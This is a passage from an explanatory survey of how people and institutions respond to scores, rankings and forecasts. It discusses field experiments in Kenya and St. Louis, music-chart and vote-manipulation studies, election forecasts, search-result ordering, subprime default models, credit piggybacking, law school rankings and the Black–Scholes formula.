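The original simulation also assumes a mild response. Everyone has the same ε, so all borrowers shift their features by the same amount and any linear model still ranks them in the same order. A bank that could freely adjust the constant term in its formula would recover its original weights as soon as it refitted. The formula that Perdomo and colleagues give has no separate, unpenalized constant, which may partly explain why retraining diverged. Because all borrowers shift equally, the simulation provides little evidence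 about unequal gaming ability, which causes the harm in the two-applicant example and in Frankel and Kartik's model.

*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) extends the theory to changes that also affect outcomes, but says the literature is still far from applicable in real social settings. To apply the theory, a bank would need to know how much real people change their behavior and how much this varies from person to person. Researchers in Kenya investigated both by paying people according to a score.

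## Field experiments: people who are paid according to a score

Some lenders in Kenya base loan sizes partly on how applicants use their phones. In 2018, 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind, known as "digital credit". Borrowers have good reason to find out what the lenders reward. One fraudster spent months testing a lender's formula with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a single day. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) built an app that imitated these lenders and used it to measure how 1,557 people responded to known scoring rules.

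The participants were adult smartphone owners who could travel to a research center in Nairobi. The app recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use, such as calls, texts and battery level, and offered them a new way to earn money each week. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they predicted characteristics such as income from phone use and paid people according to the predictions. Payments under the published rules averaged just under $4 a week, compared with $4.80 for a typical digital loan at the time. Participants kept the money, though, so they probably had more reason to change their behavior than someone borrowing the same amount.

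### What each behavior costs to change

In each of the first 19 weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each participant either a flat payment or a payment for one behavior, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. (A shilling was worth about one US cent.) They also chose the rate at random and occasionally made it negative, so people lost money for the behavior. Comparing the incentive weeks with the flat-payment weeks shows how much each behavior responds to money.

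Björkegren and colleagues assumed quadratic costs, as in the theory of strategic classification. Someone who earns β cents per unit of a behavior then increases it by β/c units, where c measures how hard the behavior is to change. People responded roughly in proportion to the payment, as this formula implies, but seemed to respond less to penalties than to rewards.

| Behavior | Estimated c | Weekly increase if each unit earns 1 cent |
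|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Number of people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |
| Average call length, in seconds | 3.1 million | Almost 0 |

Texts are easy to send, while receiving a call requires someone else's help. The individual estimates are rough. A direct comparison of weeks gave about 25 extra texts for each cent paid, with a standard error of 16. The estimate of c also moves towards infinity when the data show little response, so the figure for call length shows only that payments had no clear effect.

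People also differed in how easily they could change their behavior. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Self-reported technical skill explained only a little of this difference, making changes about 9 per cent easier. The differences between people were largest for the behaviors that were easiest to change on average.

### The strategy-robust rule

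A standard scoring rule has a constant α and a set of weights β, chosen to minimize the average of

(y − α − β·x)²,

where x is a person's behavior in the flat-rate weeks and y is the amount the researchers would like to pay them. For income, y rose to a maximum of 1,000 shillings, or about $10, for the top tenth of earners.

Björkegren and colleagues' strategy-robust rule replaces x with the behavior they expect once people know the weights. It minimizes the average of

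(y − α − β·(x + Cᵢ⁻¹β))²,

where Cᵢ contains person i's costs of changing each behavior. The weights appear twice, as a model's parameters do in performative risk. The researchers estimated the rule in three steps:

1. They averaged each person's behavior over the flat-rate weeks to estimate x.
2. They used the random payments to estimate the cost of changing each behavior and how much gaming ability varied between people.
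3. They searched for the weights with the lowest average error, drawing each person's gaming ability partly at random from the estimated range, because a lender would not know how good a particular applicant is at gaming.

They compared this rule with one fitted by LASSO, a standard form of regression that gives less useful features a weight of zero. Each rule used at most three behaviors, so that participants could read it on a small screen. The two rules for income were:

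| Behavior | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.63 cents | +0.54 cents |
| Each text sent | −0.40 cents | −0.11 cents |
| Each text received | +0.07 cents | Not used |
| Each evening text, sent or received | Not used | −0.12 cents |

The robust rule puts almost three quarters less weight on texts sent. People therefore have less reason to change how much they text, and each change affects their payment less. A typical person's gain from gaming one behavior is β²/c, which for texts sent falls from about 4.5 cents a week to 0.3 cents. Lowering α would not be enough to correct for these gains, because some people gain more than others.

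### Publishing the rule

In the last eight weeks, the researchers paid people for using their phones like a particular type of person, such as a high earner. They randomly chose the type, the rule (standard or robust), and whether to show the participant the formula. Participants who saw the formula also got a calculator that showed how much different behavior would earn.

People who did not see the formula were bad at guessing it. Across all the rules, only 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes in their behavior were in the direction that paid more, compared with 75.4 per cent when people saw the formula. Individually, most of these estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

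The table gives the typical error across all the rules, meaning the gap between what people received and what the researchers wanted to pay them. (It is the square root of the average squared error.)

| Condition | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flat-rate weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Secret formula | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Published formula, as the researchers' model predicted | $7.78 | $4.02 |
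| Published formula, actual result | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard rule increased its error by 23 per cent. Replacing the secret standard rule with a published robust one increased the error by 9.3 per cent. When both rules were published, the robust rule's error was 11 per cent lower than the standard rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021).

An earlier version of the paper, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, first written in 2018 and revised in July 2023, reported smaller losses in performance from publishing the rules: 17 per cent for the standard rule and 6 per cent for the robust one. The 6 per cent is measured against the robust rule's own performance when secret. The newer results put that loss at 11 per cent, though the robust rule still performs better than the standard one.

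The evidence for any single type is weaker. For income, the robust rule's error was $3.48 and the standard rule's was $3.68, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The pooled result also includes targets such as the number of texts a person sent in their first week. A rule for that target would probably pay people for texting, which is the easiest behavior to change. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) explain that they favored targets where the two rules clearly differed, so the robust rule's advantage would probably be smaller for a target chosen at random.

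Phone use was also a poor predictor of income in this sample. It explained about 3 per cent of the variation, which reduces the typical error by only about 1.5 per cent compared with paying everyone the same amount. Publishing the standard income rule increased its error by 3.5 per cent, so if that estimate is right, a flat payment would have been more accurate. Björkegren and colleagues attribute the weak predictions to observing a small group of similar people for a short time. A lender with better data would have more accuracy to lose from gaming, but its score might still be useful afterwards.

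The researchers' model overestimated the damage to the standard rule, predicting an error of $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. It was better at ranking the published rules from most to least accurate. Without the unexplained differences in gaming ability, it ranked the rules no better than a model in which nobody responds. This is some of the best evidence from real people for Frankel and Kartik's claim that unequal gaming causes the damage.

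### Simpler remedies and retraining

A lender could avoid most of this work by dropping the behaviors that are easiest to change. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this using the costs they had measured. For income, dropping the half that were easiest to change gave an error of $3.60 after publication, compared with $3.59 for the robust rule and $3.88 for a standard rule. For intelligence, measured with a pattern-recognition test, dropping that half was slightly worse than using the standard rule.

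A lender could also ask people to guess the costs. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers, how much Kenyans would change each behavior for a given payment. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs, but a robust rule based on them had a simulated error of $3.64 for income, though the rule made almost no difference for intelligence. Even rough knowledge of what is easy to fake may be valuable. However, these simulations rely on the same model that overestimated the damage from gaming.

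The researchers simulated repeated retraining using the measured costs, rather than testing it on their participants. Retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. The decline was small for income, but for intelligence the retrained rule ended up less accurate than the original. In another simulation, with invented costs, retraining on only the latest data was still alternating between two very bad rules after 1,000 rounds. Retraining on all the data so far settled on a rule with a squared error of 7.2, close to the robust rule's 6.9.

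The experiment randomized both the payments and the publication of the formula, so it gives good evidence that people change their behavior in response to a rule they can see. But participants faced a new challenge each week, which left little time for anyone to share or sell tricks. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards had months to work and much more money at stake. Expensive tricks that were pointless for $4 could be worthwhile for a large loan, so the costs measured in the experiment may not predict how people would respond when a loan is at stake.

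### A loan sold to raise a credit score

The Kenyan experiment could measure gaming but not improvement, because changing how someone used their phone did not change their income. Taking out a loan to raise a credit score can change both the score and the borrower's ability to repay. In *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022) studied credit-builder loans, which are sold for this purpose. These loans can add a good record to a poor or empty credit file, as can being added to a relative's credit card as an authorized user.

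The trial took place at the St. Louis Community Credit Union, which puts $600 in a restricted account for the customer. The customer pays about $54 a month for a year and gets $50 back after each payment. The credit union takes almost no risk, and the customer pays about $48 in fees for a record of regular payments. Credit bureaus list the loan as an ordinary installment loan and record any late payments.

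Burke and colleagues recruited 1,531 members who were interested in the loan. They randomly chose 789 to be allowed to open one immediately and told the other 742 to complete about 50 minutes of online financial education first. Staff often waived this requirement, and only six people started the course, but the requirement still put many people off. Within 18 months, 30 per cent of the first group had opened a loan, compared with 12 per cent of the second.

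Easier access to the loan changed credit scores by an average of −1.9 points (standard error 2.7) on a scale from 300 to 850, and had no clear effect on whether people had a score at all. Burke and colleagues call the effect on scores a fairly precise zero, which is reasonable for the effect of offering the loan. But easier access led only 18 in every 100 people to open a loan, so the effect on those people could be about 5.5 times as large. For them, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 40 points to a gain of about 19.

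The effect also varied widely between borrowers. Burke and colleagues used a machine learning method called a causal forest to search for characteristics that separated people who benefited from people who were harmed. The clearest was how much installment borrowing they already had. After six months, easier access had raised scores by about 15 points among the third with the least and lowered them by about 17 points among the third with the most. The pattern was similar after 12 months, but the causal forest showed no evidence of differing effects at 18 months.

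The people with the most existing debt fell behind on more payments, apparently mostly on their other loans. Even a payment of $54 a month, nearly all of which they could withdraw immediately, seems to have been too much for some of them. Their lower scores may therefore have been accurate, because in trying to raise their scores they had become less reliable borrowers.

People who opened the loan went on to have scores about 11 points higher than those who did not, after adjusting for their starting scores. Since the average effect of access was close to zero, Burke and colleagues conclude that the loan attracted people whose finances were already improving. If so, knowing that someone opened one is useful to other lenders. Their conclusion is less certain because the confidence interval is wide enough that the loan itself could have caused an 11-point gain.

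The trial did not settle whether these loans make credit scores worse at predicting default, the question closest to Goodhart's law. In one early abstract, Burke and colleagues wrote that the loan made credit histories more precise. In another, they reported suggestive evidence that it sometimes weakened the score's power to predict default. In the published article, they moved the analysis to an appendix and wrote that their data were too limited for firm conclusions.

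A trial at one credit union is also too small to show how the wider market would adapt. If millions of people took out these loans, lenders might trust a short record of on-time payments less, and scoring companies might refit their formulas. Burke and colleagues suggest that credit bureaus list credit-builder loans separately, which would let a refitted score weight them differently from ordinary loans.

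## Experiments that vary the forecast or ranking people see

The trials in Kenya and St. Louis mainly varied what people could earn or borrow. Other researchers have varied the measurement or forecast itself: a song's apparent popularity, a candidate's reported chance of winning, or the order of search results. They randomly assigned what each person saw, which helps show, for example, whether a song gets downloads because it is good or because it tops a chart.

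### The music market

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Their two experiments had 14,341 participants, mostly from a website for teenagers. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this group into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so that they could watch the same market develop eight separate times. They used a song's share of downloads among the visitors who saw no counts as a measure of its quality.

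In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, visitors who saw the counts got a single column with the most downloaded song at the top. In both experiments, downloads were more unequally distributed in all eight worlds than in the group without counts, and a song's success varied more from world to world than chance alone would explain. Both effects were larger in the second experiment, though some of the increase may have come from visitors starting at the top of the page. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

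*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) reanalyzed the data and found that popularity affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Using other people's choices to decide what to try is fairly sensible. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (2025) compares it to picking a busy restaurant in an unfamiliar city.

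### Whether a false ranking corrects itself

In *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) deliberately inverted the popularity ranking. The most popular song swapped download counts with the least popular, the second most popular with the second least popular, and so on. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the inverted ranking did not persist across the whole market, partly because the very best songs recovered their popularity.

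Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalyzed this experiment and several others and argued that false popularity usually corrects itself. In the music market, the gap between quality and popularity had largely closed by the end of the experiment and still seemed to be closing. This can happen even though the false counts were self-fulfilling for most songs, because a bad song with an inflated count can get more downloads than it would have with its true count, but fewer than it needs to keep its rank.

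In van de Rijt's argument, people choose one after another between A and a better option, B, and each person sees A's share of the earlier choices, s. Let R(s) be the chance that the next person chooses A. A's false lead can last only if R(s) is at least s, and the argument rests on this condition. R is much like the response function in Simon's election theorem, except that people respond to popularity instead of a forecast.

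In van de Rijt's example, 15 per cent of people would choose A if they knew nothing about anyone else's choice, but by accident 95 per cent of the first people choose it. Later people give equal weight to their own taste and the crowd's, so R(s) is halfway between 15 per cent and s. With equal batches of people, the example continues as follows:

| Batch | A's share of all earlier choices | Share of this batch choosing A |
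|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 55% |
| 3 | 75% | 45% |
| 4 | 65% | 40% |
| 8 | 48.5% | 31.8% |

From the third batch on, most people choose B, but A keeps its overall lead until the seventh. A's share eventually returns to 15 per cent, which is what it would have been without any influence. Hardt's result about the stable signal gives the same limit, since this is uniform feedback with a strength of 0.5.

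The correction is much slower than in Hardt's model. A platform that refits only to the latest batch would halve the error every round. But a download count includes every past choice, so the total number of choices has to grow about fourfold to halve the error. If the feedback had a strength of 0.9, the total would have to grow about a thousandfold. A chart could therefore take years to correct itself.

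Real people seem to follow others weakly enough for errors to be corrected. In Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, which van de Rijt also reanalyzed, participants compared the lengths of lines after hearing five to eight actors give the same wrong answer. 37 per cent went along with it, or 9 per cent if one person had given the right answer. Since even unanimous support for an error persuaded only a minority, the error could not have sustained itself. Van de Rijt also ran a new experiment with longer sequences of choices, and the better option came to dominate in every trial.

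These results apply when people can find an unpopular option as easily as a popular one, and when popularity doesn't make an option more valuable. Many real rankings don't meet the first condition. If popularity mainly affects which songs people try, as Krumme and colleagues found, a good song far down a list of millions might never get the listeners it needs to recover. Hardt's result is similarly limited because it requires every kind of item to keep appearing.

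### A single vote on a comment

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, tested a much smaller distortion on a working website. The site's name is confidential, but MIT News, in *How online ratings affect your judgment*, compares it to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down. Over five months, the researchers randomly gave each of 101,281 new comments one false up-vote, one false down-vote or neither.

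The false up-vote made positive ratings 32 per cent more likely and raised comments' final ratings by an average of 25 per cent. The false down-vote had no such lasting effect because, as *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* explains, it attracted enough extra up-votes to cancel the extra down-votes. Comments given a false down-vote had slightly higher final ratings than comments given no false vote, though the difference could have been due to chance.

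So a single false up-vote was self-fulfilling, while a single false down-vote was roughly self-correcting. A model with only one feedback strength, such as Hardt's basic one, cannot represent this difference. The lasting effect of the up-vote doesn't necessarily contradict van de Rijt. Readers can vote for more than one comment, so comments compete less directly than his two options do. Most comments probably also stop attracting votes long before later votes could correct a mistake.

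### Election forecasts and turnout

Election forecasters can report a candidate's expected share of the vote or their chance of winning. The two numbers look very different because a small lead in the polls can make victory very likely. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) reports two experiments on how people respond to these numbers.

In the first, they described an imaginary US Senate race to 4,151 people and randomly showed them a candidate's expected vote share, the equivalent chance of winning, or both. When the forecast share was 55 per cent, people who saw it expected the candidate to get 56.5 per cent of the vote. People who saw the equivalent 87 per cent chance of winning expected 64.6 per cent, which would be a landslide. About 93 per cent of people in each group said they would vote.

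Saying this costs nothing, so in the second experiment voting cost money. The 1,171 participants each started with $15 and played five rounds of a game between two teams. In each round, players could pay $1 to vote for their team. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a randomly chosen vote share and chance of winning. Each player then won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost.

Moving the chance of winning 20 percentage points away from even lowered voting by 3.4 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and moving it 40 points lowered voting by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The vote share had no detectable effect, but it varied only from 40 to 60 per cent, while the chance of winning varied from 1 to 90 per cent. In follow-up experiments, the size of the group made no detectable difference, so players don't seem to have calculated how likely their vote was to be decisive.

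Lower turnout doesn't necessarily change who wins. Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that people on the likely winning and losing sides responded differently, so a forecast that everyone saw might keep similar numbers of voters home on both sides. They argue that the 2016 presidential election was different because the websites publishing these forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences. Hillary Clinton lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than a percentage point each. If the forecasts kept more of her supporters home than Donald Trump's, they were partly self-defeating.

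In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman accepted that a stated chance of winning makes people expect a more one-sided result, but was unsure whether this could swing an election. Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen had found the same misperception in their own experiments. Across four of their studies, with 854 people, it had no significant effect on whether people intended to vote (p = 0.13). Gelman considered an earlier, smaller version of this null result too noisy to be conclusive. Westwood and colleagues' objection that people can easily say they will vote without doing so also applies to the result.

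Urminsky added that people misjudge close races least, and a few missing voters matter most in those races. This is a good argument if the forecast correctly shows that the race is close. But in 2016, forecasters gave Clinton a 70 to 99 per cent chance of winning a race that turned out to be very close.

Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 points lower when people voted after exit polls were published. An exit poll removes far more uncertainty than a forecast, so 12 points is probably near the upper limit of a forecast's effect. They also cite field experiments in which telephone calls about a close race raised turnout among the people reached, but postcards had no effect.

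An accidental test occurred on election night in 2018, when the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight misread partial results and briefly gave the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning the House of Representatives. Betting odds moved the same way, and US government bond yields rose temporarily. But traders could see the same partial results that had misled the forecasters, so the forecast may not have caused these moves.

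Even a reliable estimate of the effect on turnout would not be enough to find the correct public forecast in Simon's theorem, because that forecast depends on the candidates' vote shares.

### The order of search results

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results. The case depended partly on how much traffic a website loses when it appears lower on the page. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) found a way to measure this without access to Google's algorithm. Their browser extension rearranged the results on a user's screen before they became visible, which added a delay of about 40 milliseconds.

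Eighty-five volunteers used the extension for their everyday searches over five months. For each new search, the extension randomly chose an arrangement. The researchers excluded each person's first four days, when people might have been thinking about the experiment. After this and other exclusions, 45,625 clicks remained, almost 99 per cent of them on Google.

Moving the top result to second place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent, and moving it to third cut its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with a shopping box, the top result lost 66 per cent of its clicks to the combined effect of ads, the box and a drop of one place. These pages made up only 3.2 per cent of the data, so that figure is less certain. The volunteers were people the researchers had contacted personally, but the Commission had reported a similar loss in Britain for a drop of two places.

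The results give a lower limit on Google's performative power over clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues illustrate this with a shopping site that gets 80 per cent of its visitors from Google, with 70 per cent of those visitors arriving when the site is one of the top two results. Under their assumptions, Google could redirect about 30 per cent of the site's traffic with small changes to the results page.

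Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks, so a company that ranked results by raw clicks would have little reason to change any of the orders, including the ones the researchers had scrambled. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all of these orders as close to performatively stable. This is less hopeful than the result from the music market, but a swap among Google's top three results is a much smaller mistake than an inverted chart, so users had less to correct.

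Clicks still contained information about quality. Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were moved there. A company could recover the better order by varying the order and comparing how results did in the same position. Hardt's stable signal exists here only in the weaker sense that such an experiment could find it, while ordinary retraining on clicks might never do so.

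### From one response to a repeated loop

The search and election experiments measured single responses, and the researchers chose each display at random, regardless of earlier responses. In the music market and on the comment site, people's choices changed what later visitors saw, but the rule for turning choices into a display stayed the same, and nobody refitted a model.

A single measurement could be enough to predict where repeated retraining would lead if people kept responding in the same way, but they may respond differently once a ranking has been bad for a while. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that one altered page doesn't affect how someone treats the next, which is plausible when the changes are small and random. If a search engine always put worse results first, its users might learn to scroll down or go elsewhere. An earlier experiment on Bing, which formed part of the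 Commission's case, ended after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality. The large effect of first place may depend on trust that people have built over years of finding good results there.

Voters could also learn to discount forecasts that often prove wrong. In the voting game, the forecasts were random and their effect did not noticeably fade, but players had little chance to learn in five rounds that the numbers were meaningless.

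The music market also left out changes in taste. Each person could take part only once, so the songs they heard could not affect what they wanted to hear the next time. On a real music service, the same listeners keep coming back, and the quality a ranking is supposed to measure may depend on what earlier rankings led them to play.

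## Records of deployed scores, rankings and pricing models

Subprime mortgages go mostly to people with poor credit histories. Lenders in the United States sold about 30 per cent of new subprime mortgages to investors as securities in 1997, and almost 85 per cent in 2006. In *The failure of models that predict failure*, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015) argued that this growth in securitization changed which borrowers got loans, and so undermined the models that investors and regulators used to predict default. Securitization was not randomly assigned to lenders, so their argument depends on ruling out other explanations.

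### Lenders who no longer kept their loans

In a working paper with the same title, Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009) divided what a lender can learn about a borrower into hard and soft information. Hard information is anything the lender can document and pass on, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. Soft information takes time to collect, and an outsider cannot verify it. An example is a loan officer's impression that an applicant may soon lose their job.

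A lender that keeps a loan loses money if the borrower defaults, so it has reason to pay for soft information, such as what an interview reveals, when the hard information is inconclusive. If it sells the loan instead, the price depends only on what investors can see. Even if an interview reveals that an applicant is likely to default, the lender can make the loan and sell it for as much as any other with the same credit score and interest rate, so it earns nothing from the money spent on the interview. In the theoretical model of Rajan and colleagues, lenders stop collecting soft information once they expect to sell a large enough share of their loans.

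Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score. Eighty of them have a 10 per cent chance of defaulting, and the other 20 have a 50 per cent chance. A lender that interviews everyone turns away the 20, and 10 per cent of its borrowers default. A lender that skips the interviews accepts everyone, and 18 per cent default. A model fitted to the first lender's records would also predict 10 per cent for the second lender's borrowers, since their scores are the same. That prediction is accurate only for borrowers screened by interview, and the records don't include the interviews.

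In this account, lenders respond to the way investors price loans, so the same score comes to describe a riskier group of people even though borrowers do nothing differently. Rajan and colleagues regard this as an example of the Lucas critique.

Outsiders can't observe soft information, so the researchers looked at interest rates for signs that it was being lost. Credit scores and loan-to-value ratios together explained about 3 per cent of the variation in rates on new subprime loans in 1997, and almost 50 per cent by 2006. The spread of rates among borrowers with the same score also shrank, by about 6.8 per cent a year for scores below 600, where soft information matters most, and by 2.5 per cent a year for higher scores. The published article adds that a loan's interest rate became a worse predictor of default, as one would expect if lenders were no longer using private knowledge to set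 it.

### How far the default model fell behind

Rajan and colleagues then fitted a default model to loans issued from 1997 to 2000, and used it to predict how many later loans would default within two years. It predicted too few defaults in every year from 2001 to 2006, and the error kept growing. For loans issued in 2004, it predicted that about 6 per cent would default, but 13.9 per cent did.

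The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and for those who borrowed a large share of the home's value. Among loans issued in 2006, a credit score 70 points higher was associated with an error about a third smaller. From 2003 onwards, the errors were also larger for borrowers who gave the lender little or no proof of their income and assets. An interview would have revealed most about these borrowers. As a check, the researchers fitted a model to the earliest loans with little documentation and predicted defaults on similar loans issued in 1999 and 2000, before securitization took off. The average error was close to zero.

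They also refitted the model each year on all earlier loans, and then added the change in house prices over the two years after each loan as an input. The table shows how far the predicted default rate fell below the actual rate, in percentage points.

| Loans issued in | Fitted once, to 1997–2000 | Refitted each year | Refitted and given later house prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 14.7 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
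| 2006 | 25.5 | 15.1 | 6.1 |

Refitting removed about two fifths of the error, but the model still lagged because it was fitted to older loans while lenders kept changing their behaviour. Rajan and colleagues warn that the usual advice to collect a longer history can make this worse, since it adds data from when lenders behaved differently. The rating agency Standard & Poor's adjusted its model only in November 2007, after the crisis had begun, raising predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 per cent.

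Falling house prices are the obvious alternative explanation, and they account for much of the error in 2005 and 2006 (last column). They can't explain the earlier errors, because national prices did not fall in the two years after the 2001–2004 loans were made. The researchers also considered whether securitization had only lowered lenders' cost of funds, allowing them to lend to riskier people. In that case, lenders should have charged those people more, and interest rates would have spread out instead of converging.

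Another possibility is that borrowers had learned to inflate their scores. An inflated score should fall soon after the borrower gets the loan. In a separate set of records, such falls were more common among people with high scores, but the model's errors were largest among people with low scores. This is fairly good evidence that inflated scores were not the main cause.

The evidence for lost soft information is indirect. Rajan and colleagues knew how much the whole market securitized each year, but not how much each lender did, and they measured house prices only by state. They therefore could not rule out that some of what remains came from local slumps that hit poorly documented borrowers hardest. They also accept that securitization and house prices may have worsened each other's effects.

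### Borrowed credit histories

An American can also get a better credit score from someone else's payments. An authorized user can use another person's credit card without being liable for the debt, and the card's full history, including the years before the user was added, appears on the user's credit record. Federal rules dating from 1975 require lenders to consider such cards when the cardholder is the applicant's spouse. Women had complained that they couldn't get credit because lenders reported a couple's accounts in the husband's name alone. Credit records generally don't show which authorized users are spouses, so scoring companies traditionally counted the cards for all of them.

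In 2007, companies began selling places on strangers' credit card accounts, a practice known as piggybacking. The buyer gets the account's history but not the card or the account number. Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, studied how much this could distort credit scores. They used about 232,000 records from a nationally representative sample and built their own scoring model by imitating the industry's methods.

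In one simulation, Avery and colleagues added people as authorized users to an old account with a good payment record, a practice known as piggybacking. The potential gains in credit score were large, particularly for people who had few accounts or a short history. Adding an old account changes a record with two accounts much more than one with twenty. Avery and colleagues conclude that piggybacking can make it easier to borrow without making the borrower any more likely to repay.

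They also refitted the model without any authorized-user accounts. Most people's scores barely changed. More than a third of people had at least one such account, but only 1.3 per cent had more of them than accounts of their own. The refitted model was slightly worse at predicting who would fall behind on payments, probably because authorized users tended to be good borrowers anyway, so deleting the accounts removed useful information. Authorized users had higher scores than other people on VantageScore, a commercial credit score that ignores these accounts.

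But the records ended in 2004, before companies began selling places on strangers' cards. If many poor credit risks bought places, these accounts would become less useful for predicting repayment, and a model fitted to the old records would give them too much weight. Fair Isaac, which produces the widely used FICO score, responded to piggybacking by giving these accounts less weight. Frankel and Kartik recommend the same kind of adjustment in their theory of manipulable data, but the theory doesn't show whether Fair Isaac reduced the weight by the right amount.

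Most authorized users on a credit card haven't bought anything with it, and a family member may add a child as young as 13. Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison used 16 years of credit data to study the effects of being added. Money (2026) reported that about 16 per cent of 21-year-olds are authorized users, nearly twice the share in 2010. The cardholder's credit history raises their scores by about 30 points on average, and by between 22 and 42 depending on how long they have been on the card. They were 2.7 percentage points more likely than others to be approved for a car loan and 2.9 points more likely to get a mortgage.

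People with borrowed credit history were riskier than their scores indicated. They were 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than people who started with the same score but had no borrowed history. For those with the longest borrowed histories, the difference was 1.7 to 1.9 percentage points.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that authorized users are good borrowers, because the two studies make different comparisons. Suppose being an authorized user indicates enough reliability to justify 10 extra points, but the formula adds 30. Authorized users would then be more reliable than the average person but less reliable than other people with the same score. The remedy would be to give the accounts less weight rather than ignore them.

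The comparison has a weakness, however, because a higher score also gets people more loans, which gives them more payments to miss. Some of the extra missed payments may have come from this additional borrowing, in which case the higher score helped cause the defaults that make it look inflated. The credit-builder trial in St. Louis suggests that an extra debt can lead to missed payments among people who already owe a lot. Credit records alone cannot easily separate the two explanations, because a longer borrowed history both inflates the score more and makes loans easier to get.

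*Money* reported that authorized users' scores tend to fall after a few years to a level that better reflects their reliability, but by then many have their loan. In *Born to be Subprime*, Bach, Campa and colleagues found longer-lasting effects among young people who inherit their parents' credit histories. Their initial scores were very persistent and affected their later access to credit, including whether they had a mortgage. The inherited histories affected these outcomes only through the initial scores.

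### Rankings and formulas that people learned to follow

Law schools find it harder than borrowers to ignore a score, because their applicants, graduates and donors can all read it. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed administrators and faculty to study how the schools responded.

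Some responses changed only the numbers. The formula counted the test scores of full-time students, so some schools moved applicants with low scores into part-time programs. Some also gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs, which raised the share of graduates with jobs. Other responses changed the schools themselves. Administrators moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores, and spent more on publicity aimed at the people who rated schools' reputations.

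Reputation surveys made up 40 per cent of a school's score at the time. Few academics or lawyers know much about most of the country's law schools. Espeland and Sauder argue that survey respondents therefore rely on what they remember of earlier rankings. A small, possibly accidental difference in rank can then become a difference in reputation, which affects the next ranking. It may also become a real difference in quality if better students choose the higher-ranked school.

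A school's rank and its reputation would also move together if both followed its quality. The magazine ranked every accredited school, which left no similar group of unranked schools for comparison. The interviews help because administrators could describe what they did and why, but a dean may also find it convenient to blame the magazine for an unpopular decision that competition for students would have forced anyway. The evidence that schools gamed particular parts of the formula is stronger, because they would have little reason to move weak applicants into part-time programs unless the ranking counted only full-time students.

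In financial markets, one formula became more accurate as people used it. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, by a certain date. The Black–Scholes formula, published in 1973, calculates what an option should cost from the strike price, the current share price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility (how much its price varies). Volatility is the only one of these that can't be observed directly. A trader can therefore work backwards from an option's market price to find the volatility it implies. If the formula is right, options on the same share that expire on the same day should all imply the same volatility, whatever their strike price.

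Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003) traces the formula's use at the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which also opened in 1973. Early market prices often differed considerably from the formula's. Traders began carrying printed sheets of the formula's prices onto the trading floor, buying options that traded below those prices and selling options that traded above them. Such trades push market prices towards the formula's, and over the following years the two became much closer. The gap widened again after the stock market crash of October 1987. Since then, options that protect against a large fall have cost more than the formula implies, so implied volatility is higher at low strike prices.

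MacKenzie and Millo argue that the formula helped create the price pattern it described. MacKenzie later suggested that it may also have helped end it. Before the crash, many institutions used a strategy called portfolio insurance, which applied option theory by selling as the market fell. Their selling may have deepened the crash, and the crash led traders to expect the kind of sudden fall that the formula's assumptions exclude.

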